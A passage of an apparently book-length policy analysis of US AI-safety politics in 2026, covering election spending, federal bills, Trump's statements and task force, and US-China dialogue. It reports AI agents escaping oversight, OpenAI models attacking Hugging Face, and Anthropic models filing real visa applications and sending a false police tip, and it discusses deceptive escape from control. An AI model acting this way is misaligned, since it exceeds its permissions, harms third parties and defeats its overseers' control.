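Much of the money in these races went through super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums for political advertising but may not coordinate it with a candidate. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by 6 November. Of this, $27.9 million came from groups that favoured light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stricter rules. The second set includes both safety advocates and populists who mainly object to the power of AI companies.

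Leading the Future's biggest donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who gave $25 million with his wife, Anna. The group finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. On the other side, Public First Action, a nonprofit at the centre of a network of super PACs, received much of its money from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reported a first donation of $20 million, and Gage puts the total at $40 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers also gave to the network's super PACs.

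Public First's network backed Wiener, who won the seat Pelosi was giving up. The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reports that his opponent conceded the day after the election. His victory shows that a politician can write two AI safety bills, anger several of the largest companies in his state and still win higher office there. It is weaker evidence about voters elsewhere, because San Francisco would have sent a Democrat to Congress in any case, and Wiener had represented the city in Sacramento for almost ten years, working on housing and many other issues.

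Bores's defeat is even harder to interpret. Leading the Future wanted him to lose and he did, which may discourage other ambitious legislators from sponsoring a bill like his. But Lasher, who won, co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the result is weak evidence that voters disliked it. Lasher also had strong local ties as a former aide to Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman who held the seat.

Bores lost to Lasher, so the method of imagining the most plausible rival in the ally's place can be applied here to the actual winner. Lasher will probably vote for most of the AI bills that Bores would have supported. But co-sponsoring a bill only requires a signature, while Bores had drafted one, negotiated it with a hostile industry and made AI his main subject. The movement seems to have lost a specialist who could write bills, more than a vote.

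The wider results were good for advocates of regulation, though Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Two populist groups targeted ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Gage warns that most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the wave. The same caution should apply to Leading the Future's losses. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less from now on, and they may do so whether or not it ever mattered much.

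Public First had tried to support candidates in both parties. The leading Democrats it backed won, but the Republicans mostly lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was an exception. By 1984 the nuclear freeze had become largely a Democratic cause in Congress, even though Republican voters supported it. AI safety could become one too, simply because its Republican allies lose their elections.

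### Hawley, Sanders and a new caucus

Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the oldest of the main congressional proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and prevent developers from releasing an advanced system unless they took part. A year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

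The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of AI that far surpasses human abilities, called the Hawley-Blumenthal bill "a great first step". But MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* also identifies a large gap in the bill. It argues that companies should have to tell the government about a system before they start training it or use it internally, because a dangerous system could do harm before its release. Legislators tend to start by regulating releases because those are the easiest step for a regulator to see.

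Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has gone further and called for a pause. In December 2025 he proposed a moratorium on building data centres for AI, which would limit developers' computing power without forbidding them to train any particular model. The proposal also appeals to people who care more about their electricity bills than about losing control of AI. In November 2026 voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Gage's count. Hashim notes that Goldman Sachs warned investors that short moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion of American capacity. County boards and town referendums may therefore impose the most popular part of a pause, for reasons that have little to do with AI safety.

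Twenty-six members of Congress, seven of them Republicans, founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is a voluntary group that cannot bring a bill to a vote, but it can give members a place to learn the subject and meet advocates. Members risk very little by joining, as the pairing of safety with innovation in the name suggests. Sponsoring a bill is a somewhat better test of support, and only one Republican has sponsored any of the three main proposals that were under consideration in early December.

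### From a 300-page draft to three bills

The first of those proposals began as a bipartisan bargain. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have created federal rules for frontier AI and preempted, or overridden, state laws on the subject for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

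Preemption put advocates in a difficult position because they had reason to like the rest of the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI, but judged that its sweeping preemption made it worse than no law at all. Bullock argued that Congress could have fixed this by narrowing the preemption.

The draft was broader in some ways than the state laws it would have replaced. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that SB 53 and the RAISE Act count a risk as catastrophic only if the death or damage would come from a single incident, and the draft did not require this. The draft also let an event qualify as a critical safety incident before it had hurt anyone. But it left out cases where a model uses deception to escape its developer's control or monitoring, which many safety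 advocates consider the most important warning sign.

Trahan and Obernolte introduced a shorter version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Two more members of each party joined them (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, this version would override only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, and would leave the states most of their authority over how people use AI. It would also set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work in an emergency (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

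Senators were meanwhile negotiating a separate bill. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to avoid foreseeable harm) and let the government block unsafe models. It too would have overridden state AI laws.

By 4 December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger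 state laws.

### The advocates' minimum, clause by clause

Two days after the Senate draft was reported, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories, published the letter. It cites a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped human oversight, and the accounts of several whistleblowers. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies signed alongside AI safety groups. Bores also signed, three months after his defeat.

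The letter sets out a "minimum threshold" for any federal law. The government must set binding, enforceable safety standards. Independent evaluators must examine advanced models, and the letter calls for more scrutiny before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Federal law must set minimum standards that states can exceed. The table compares these demands with the July version of the FRONTIER Act and the three proposals of early December.

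| | Binding federal standards | Mandatory independent evaluation | Room for stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act, July** | Relies on disclosure, incident reports and audits | Yes, by outside verification organisations | Not for new laws on audits, incident reports or risk disclosure |
| **FRONTIER Act, revised** | No | Yes, by outside verification organisations | Yes |
| **MONITOR Act** | Yes, as a condition of approval for release | Yes, by outside verification organisations | Yes |
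| **SAFE AI Act, draft** | Yes, set by government | Yes, by government evaluators inside the companies | Yes |

The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the first demand, which is in bold type in the letter. A company could face audits and large fines under such a law and still have no federal safety standard to meet. Schiff's bill goes much further by requiring approval before a company can release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a licensing regime. The SAFE AI Act would have the government set the standards and let the secretary of commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

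All the proposals call for evaluation, but they rely on different evaluators. Schiff and Trahan would use independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check a developer's work. These organisations risk becoming dependent on the industry they inspect. The July FRONTIER Act ordered an annual report to Congress on whether they remained independent, so its sponsors evidently saw the problem. The SAFE AI Act would place government staff in the companies to test models before internal or public use. This answers the letter's request most directly and partly addresses MIRI's complaint about Hawley and Blumenthal. An approval that applies only on release would not cover a model that a company kept for its own research.

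The advocates have done very well on state laws. Within six months, Trahan's proposal went from preempting state laws for three years, to a narrower preemption, to leaving stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call the general change "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since the summer's incidents and the November election also came between the first draft and the last. The change also had a drawback for Trahan, because Obernolte is not formally on the revised bill, though she says they are still talking.

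The SAFE AI Act does more than the letter asked. It would make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. It is also the first bill to address the pace of AI development directly. It would let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

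A delayed start and optional powers weaken this bill. Apart from the emergency power to halt a model, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, two months before a presidential election. The bill also allows but does not require the centre to limit the growth of capabilities. The freeze resolution left the two governments to "decide when and how" to stop, and this draft leaves a similar choice to whoever runs the Commerce Department.

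Some of the dilution came earlier, from the advocates themselves. The letter does not ask for a pause or any limit on how capable models may become. It does not even ask for a power to block a dangerous model, which all three December proposals contain. PauseAI did not sign it. The Future of Life Institute and MIRI's Malo Bourgon did, although both organisations have called for much more drastic measures. The modest list probably made it easier to recruit consumer groups, but it also meant that senators first heard the movement's minimum demands. Randall Kehler of the freeze campaign later thought his own movement had gone wrong by asking Congress for the pieces it might accept.

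A few legislators offered more than the minimum here, which is encouraging, but sponsors risk little by using strong language in a bill that is not close to a vote. The nuclear freeze resolution was much weaker by the time the House passed it. The test for the SAFE AI Act will be whether its standards, liability rules and limits on growth remain after a committee has revised it.

### Seniority, committees and the veto

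Wiener knows more about drafting AI law than almost anyone in Congress, but he arrives as one of its most junior members. In *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, Pho (2026) points out that his record does not guarantee him any power over AI policy as a freshman. In Sacramento he could choose a subject, write the bill and steer it through himself. In the House, senior members and party leaders control which bills advance, so a newcomer has to persuade them. His best chance may be to supply expertise to a bill that already has a senior sponsor.

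Committee approval does not guarantee a floor vote either. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. The MONITOR Act therefore had about a month to pass when it was introduced. Its real purpose, like that of the SAFE AI draft, was to get a text ready for the next Congress.

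The Democrats' victory should help with this. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to lead it when her party takes over, so her view of AI safety may soon matter more to advocates than Wiener's. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes her plan. Federal experts would set enforceable standards covering loss of human control and other dangers, and no covered model could be released until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. That would satisfy the first of the letter's demands and most of the second.

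She will still need Republican votes. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. President Trump could then veto the bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. On Hashim's figures, that would require at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone voted.

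Hashim expects a bill tougher than the July FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it, because he hates losing and AI companies are softening their opposition. This is plausible, but it depends on a guess about what Trump will do, and he says he opposes "robust" regulation. Because Congress lacks the votes to override a veto, it has to write a bill he will accept, much as Wiener did with Newsom.

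Preemption is the obvious thing for the president or Senate Republicans to ask for in return. Until the autumn, every bipartisan proposal with a serious chance of passing had to include it, and the July bargain between Trahan and Obernolte depended on it. The December bills left it out, but no one had to count votes at that stage. Maloy's support is a hopeful sign because she defends the bill partly by saying that it "leaves room for Utah" to make its own rules. Republicans who care about states' rights could take that view without sharing the movement's fears about AI, but at least four of them in the Senate would have to do so.

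The states give advocates some leverage while they wait. As long as California and New York can pass stronger laws, companies have a reason to want a single federal one, and advocates can ask for something in exchange. If Congress took that power away from the states for three years and set weak standards, advocates would lose both the state laws and the companies' reason to negotiate. Preemption could therefore do more damage than a missing clause on audits, which a later Congress could add.

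### Money from an AI company

Wiener's critics complain that Anthropic, which sells frontier AI, gave $40 million to the group whose network supported his campaign. A law that Anthropic can accept might burden smaller competitors more than it burdens Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightens the public into accepting rules that suit it. Some populists on the left want politicians to treat any donation from the AI industry as toxic, and they see a safety-minded company as one more company trying to choose its own regulators.

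Both charges could be true even if Wiener never changed a vote for money. A sponsor might listen more closely to the company that shares his concerns and lose interest in measures that would hurt it, such as a pause. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because the bill would still be respectable apart from what it left out. SB 53 looks a little like such a bill. It requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, which Anthropic was already doing, and Anthropic endorsed it.

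Wiener's best reply is the order of events. He introduced SB 1047 two years before Anthropic's first reported gift to Public First Action. The bill went further than Anthropic wanted, and the company withheld its support until he amended it, then said only that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The version without audits or a ban on dangerous releases came after Newsom's veto, which is enough to explain the change without campaign money. A candidate also can't control a super PAC's spending, since he may not coordinate with the group and can't return the money.

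This answers the accusation that Anthropic bought Wiener's beliefs, but it does not show how he will act now that he belongs to a Congress in which the company has spent heavily and will probably spend again. The useful evidence will be his vote on a measure that Anthropic opposes and safety advocates support. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth could lead to such a vote, because they would apply to Anthropic's models as well as its rivals'.

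Bores's race shows why it is difficult to refuse help from people who work in AI. Once Leading the Future had chosen him as an example, a candidate in his position could accept that help or face the advertisements with less support. Freeze Voter '84 never had to decide whether to take money from a missile manufacturer, but AI safety advocates face a comparable choice because some of the people building AI agree that it is dangerous, and those people have most of the money.

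## Presidents, ministers and agency officials on AI risk

A president can act on AI without waiting for Congress, but the next president can cancel the action just as easily. Joe Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the first international summit on AI safety, lost office eight months after it. Both men set up institutes to test AI models. Their successors kept the institutes but renamed them, and dropped or delayed binding rules for companies.

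### Biden's order and the institute that outlived it

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told a reporter that Biden was already concerned about AI and had found more to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film he watched at Camp David, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. The order required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which probably no existing model had reached, and to share their safety test results, but it gave nobody the power to stop a release. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

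People close to the AI safety movement helped shape the order. That December, Politico reported that researchers at RAND, a think tank, had helped draft it, including its reporting requirements. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. The movement's influence on the order was much more direct than any the freeze campaign had on Reagan. But almost nobody outside Washington had asked for the reporting requirements, so few voters would notice if they disappeared.

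The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports regular but had not finalized it. Scott Wiener later used the same threshold to decide which models SB 53 covers.

The US AI Safety Institute survived too. The Commerce Department had set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Congress had provided up to $10 million for it. Paul Christiano, a researcher well known for warning that AI might take over from humans, became its head of AI safety. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their new models before and after release. Congress did not pass Senator Maria Cantwell's bill to give the institute a permanent basis in law.

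The institute's director left within weeks of Trump's inauguration. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre was now to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to examine foreign models as well as American ones. That September it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also kept testing American models. OpenAI reported the same month that the centre's staff had found a way to take control of a user's session with one of OpenAI's agents, and that the company had fixed the flaw within a day.

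The testing probably continued because it took few resources and benefited both sides. The companies got free help from security specialists, and Lutnick could describe the work as part of the competition with China. The mandatory reports had no such defenders. Kamala Harris would presumably have kept them as president, so ending them looks like a real consequence of losing an ally. The loss was smaller than the revocation suggests, though, because the order had never let the government block anything.

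The centre may become more powerful than Biden's institute was. The SAFE AI Act, one of the bills waiting for the next Congress, would let the centre limit how fast models' capabilities grow. The bill's sponsors could give that power to an existing office only because Lutnick had renamed the institute instead of closing it.

### Sunak's summit after Sunak

In April 2023 Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. Sunak picked Ian Hogarth to chair it, an investor who had just published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". In a speech that October, Sunak warned that humanity might, in an extreme case, lose control of AI completely, and said he would turn the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute. He also said he would not rush to regulate.

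The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Sunak invited China against the advice of some in his party, including his predecessor, Liz Truss. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release. The participating governments also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

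Sunak called an election on 22 May 2024, the second day of the follow-up summit in Seoul, and lost it in July. His defeat should have helped AI safety advocates, because Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but Labour ministers repeatedly postponed the bill to introduce them. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

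The British institute lost less than the American one. It kept its chair, its researchers and its access to the companies' models, and it went on studying whether AI systems might escape human control. It had started with far more money, and a Conservative prime minister had set it up without antagonising Labour. When Labour took office, its ministers had not promised to abolish the institute and had no reason to embarrass its staff.

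The summits continued because other governments wanted to host them, but the focus moved away from safety. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which SB 53 later made compulsory for large developers in California. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. The American vice president, JD Vance, said there that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration. India hosted the next summit a year later and emphasized development. Bengio's report, published before each of the last two meetings, has perhaps changed less than anything else that began at Bletchley.

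If Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, had been prime minister instead of Sunak in 2023, he would probably have funded some kind of testing body, since his party later kept the one Sunak set up. He seems less likely to have called a world summit on the loss of human control in his first year or so in office. Sunak's personal interest mattered most for the steps that had to happen early, and he took them while most governments were still forming a view.

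### Trump's statements from September to November

Trump had replaced compulsory reporting with voluntary cooperation well before the autumn of 2026. In June he signed an order asking officials to arrange for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models for cybersecurity work. The White House stressed in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that the order did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of models. It also said that Trump had "eliminated" Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

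In July a group of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with much of it. The next day Trump rejected a slowdown but said guardrails could be added, according to *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026).

On 14 September Trump was far more hostile. Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' blasts data center opposition* (2026) reported that he posted that AI "taking over the World" and "destroying Humanity" was a hoax. The only guardrail AI needed, he wrote, was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He asked why the leaders of an industry would call for rules that could bankrupt them. That afternoon he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference in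 Los Angeles. Over the speaker, Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, links the outburst to David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who had been saying that a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind the alarm. Trump put the fear of AI on the same list as the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia. This made it harder for Republicans to take up the subject, since agreeing with the warnings now meant accepting something Trump had called a hoax.

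But Trump also boasted in these posts that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. The boast implies that he thought AI could be dangerous, and he seems to have objected to other people deciding what was dangerous.

Within three weeks he had brought the heads of AI companies to the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord on what he prefers to call "super intelligence". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first stated purpose was to keep America ahead. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) described the accord as one under which the industry would in effect police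 itself.

In early November, days after Republicans lost both houses of Congress, CBS asked Trump whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. He answered, "I don't mind guardrails," and was open to working with Democrats on them, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). But he worried that strict rules would drop the country to "a deep second position," and claimed that China had none. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, although those rules mostly concern political content.

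On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", which needed very careful management. The next part of his speech matters more to anyone drafting a bill, but news organisations disagree about what he said. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), based on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) interpreted this as opposition to global rules.

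The two words sound similar, so somebody may have misheard him. If he said "robust", he was ruling out nearly everything that safety advocates want from Congress, but if he said "globalist", he was rejecting a treaty or an international agency and leaving room for an American law. The second reading is plausible because he was speaking to foreign leaders, and it fits better with what he had told CBS. However, he also said he would oppose "anything to control and stifle" the technology, so neither version is very encouraging for safety advocates.

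Trump was already willing to accept guardrails on 13 September, the day before he called the danger a hoax, so the order of his statements only modestly supports the common view that he had a change of heart over these three months. In both September and November he refused to slow down, worried about China and allowed for some unspecified safeguards. His tone changed a great deal, but it mattered more that he set up an office whose job includes dealing with AI systems that misbehave.

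### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

Clayton leads the task force with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, where all three main bills in Congress would put a regulator.

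The task force had its first case within days. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The company had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form, and when the copy failed to load, the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. Another Anthropic model had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company did not notice until late September.

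The task force responded that companies must disclose such incidents and repair the harm, and called this a national security obligation. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the task force named no penalties or means of enforcement. Only Congress could have provided most of these. The task force's leaders later warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

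At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risks, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. Michael will design the system companies will use to report incidents. Clayton and the national cyber director will run a group on the accord, which Trump has called "morally binding". The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

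The next day NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency published voluntary guidance that goes further than anything Trump has said. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance mainly distinguishes ordinary cyber incidents, in which somebody attacks a computer system, from a new category. In a "super intelligence control incident", an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody asked for and so gets around the limits its operator has set. This category includes incidents that harm nobody outside the company, but excludes those in which an outsider tricked the model into misbehaving.

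This is close to the danger safety researchers have described for years, and security agencies wrote it down a month after the president they serve under called AI takeover a hoax. The guidance also covers near misses. In it, the agencies ask companies to keep tamper-proof logs, find the cause of each failure and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. The first draft of the bill by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte left out models that use deception to escape control. The guidance seems to include them, but companies can ignore it.

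Hoefer points out that an honest report would help a prosecutor or somebody suing the company, because it explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. A company therefore has a reason to report late or say little. Anthropic came forward on its own, but the task force can't assume that every developer will, so its system needs to either protect honest reports or penalize missing ones.

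### Looking for private concern

Minutes of Reagan's meetings record his wish to abolish nuclear weapons. Some AI safety advocates hope that Trump privately has similar worries about AI, but no minutes, diary or other comparable evidence has come out. Trump is also known for avoiding email, so historians may never have much evidence of his private views.

In February 2024, as a candidate, Trump told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". He was mostly talking about fake videos, one of which had shown him praising a product. The remark suggests that Basu's description of him as an enthusiast for rapid AI development "from the start" is slightly oversimplified, but it is not evidence that he fears losing control of AI systems.

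The task force is better evidence that Trump privately fears AI than any remark, because it required him to act. But a president without such fears might have done the same, since AI agents had been hacking companies, an election was a month away, and industry leaders had just asked for government help. Putting the director of national intelligence in charge suggests that Trump regards AI as a security matter, as his administration has all along.

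Any claim that Trump is secretly alarmed about AI risk, or privately thinks it is nonsense, is speculation. For now he seems less like a believer than an opponent who gives way under pressure, as Eisenhower was when he halted nuclear tests in 1958. Advocates can work out which pressures move him without knowing what he thinks, but they would be unwise to count on him to keep a concession once the pressure ends.

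### What China's leaders have said

China's leaders have talked about AI risk more steadily than American ones. In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for keeping AI under human control. A Communist Party resolution of July 2024 called for a system to oversee AI safety. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, compared safety to a car's brakes, saying a driver who doesn't trust them cannot accelerate with confidence. That April Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as great opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems.

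As Ding's comparison suggests, Chinese leaders present safety as a way to make fast development possible rather than a reason to slow down. At Shenzhen, Xi told the assembled leaders that AI and the digital economy were "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged them to use AI more widely. He also called on the United States and China to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

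American officials have reason to be wary of such appeals. The country that is behind in a race gains the most from a joint slowdown, and China has fewer advanced chips than the United States. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to such chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Gorbachev responded to similar suspicion with concessions, such as unilaterally halting Soviet nuclear tests. Xi has not yet made a comparable concession on AI, such as inviting foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre.

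Official talks have produced one clear result, an agreement between Biden and Xi in Lima in November 2024 that humans and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country was planning to hand that decision to a machine, so the promise was easy to make, but it showed that the two governments could agree on a sentence about AI and weapons during a trade dispute. Biden and Xi had also agreed in November 2023 to hold a government dialogue on AI. Their diplomats met in Geneva the following May, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides had not met for a second round when Biden left office.

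Trump has not shown much interest in building on it. He might prefer a deal with Xi to a domestic law, since he likes to negotiate with other leaders in person and a bilateral agreement would not be "globalist". This is also a guess, and his remarks at Shenzhen did not invite such a deal.

### Scientists who meet across the rivalry

Soviet scientists who had met Westerners at conferences advised Gorbachev in the 1980s. The nearest equivalent today is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small meetings that began in England in October 2023. Bengio and the British-born computer scientist Stuart Russell have taken part, as has Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and returned from the United States to teach in Beijing.

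At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on a list of things no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its makers about any of this. Diplomats can start from an agreed list without having to admit that the idea came from the other side. Later meetings took place in Venice and Shanghai.

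Yao has the attention of China's leaders. In June 2024 Xi sent him a letter praising his teaching and research. But the letter was not about the dangers of AI, and it shows only that Xi values Yao as a scientist. As with Lutz Unterseher's papers in Moscow, stronger evidence of influence would be a party document containing something specific taken from the scientists' list.

If Evangelista is right about centralised states, a handful of Chinese scientists could have a great deal of influence on their government. Scientists currently seem to have less influence on the American side. Bengio and Russell have nothing like Velikhov's access to Gorbachev, and Trump's AI adviser believes that people like them are part of a campaign to spread panic. The study that Clayton's task force has ordered from the president's science advisers may be their best chance to influence the administration.

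### Working with an unsympathetic government

Some advocates would keep working with officials whatever the president thinks. Officials usually stay in government longer than presidents, and after an accident they use whatever plans are ready. Hoefer makes a similar argument for incident reports. He thinks a shared record of what has gone wrong would show evaluators what to test for, let insurers and courts judge which precautions work, and give politicians real cases to argue about instead of hypothetical ones. The record would be just as useful to a later government that wanted strict rules.

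The October guidance is an encouraging example. GovAI, a research organisation, had recommended that companies report near misses as well as accidents, and the agencies included near misses in the guidance. GovAI may not deserve the credit, since aviation authorities have collected near-miss reports for decades and any safety engineer might have suggested it. Still, someone had to get the idea into the document, which a protest march could not have done.

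Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that people worried about AI relied too much on quietly influencing companies and officials, and neglected the public. What has happened to Biden's order since then supports her argument. Insiders got a reporting requirement into the order without first building much public support for it, and Trump removed it in an afternoon with hardly any protest. Advocates with access to officials may also soften their criticism to get another meeting, and each new working group gives them something to report to donors even if no company has changed what it does.

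The task force will make this choice harder. Trump has said that it will consult public interest groups and religious organisations, some of which have joined the campaign against unrestricted AI. These groups would be foolish to refuse, but the White House gives up nothing by inviting them. Reagan's aides were also willing to talk about peace in 1982. A group that accepts should decide beforehand what it expects to get by 12 February. It could reasonably ask for a penalty for companies that hide incidents, because Clayton's task force has already said that reporting is compulsory.

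## AI company leaders as allies

The heads of AI companies who signed Trump's voluntary accord could have slowed their own work without going to the White House. Some of them had warned of disaster for years. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Their companies have since built far more powerful systems. Advocates of slowing or regulating AI have to judge how much help to expect from the people building it.

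### Altman's changing view of licensing

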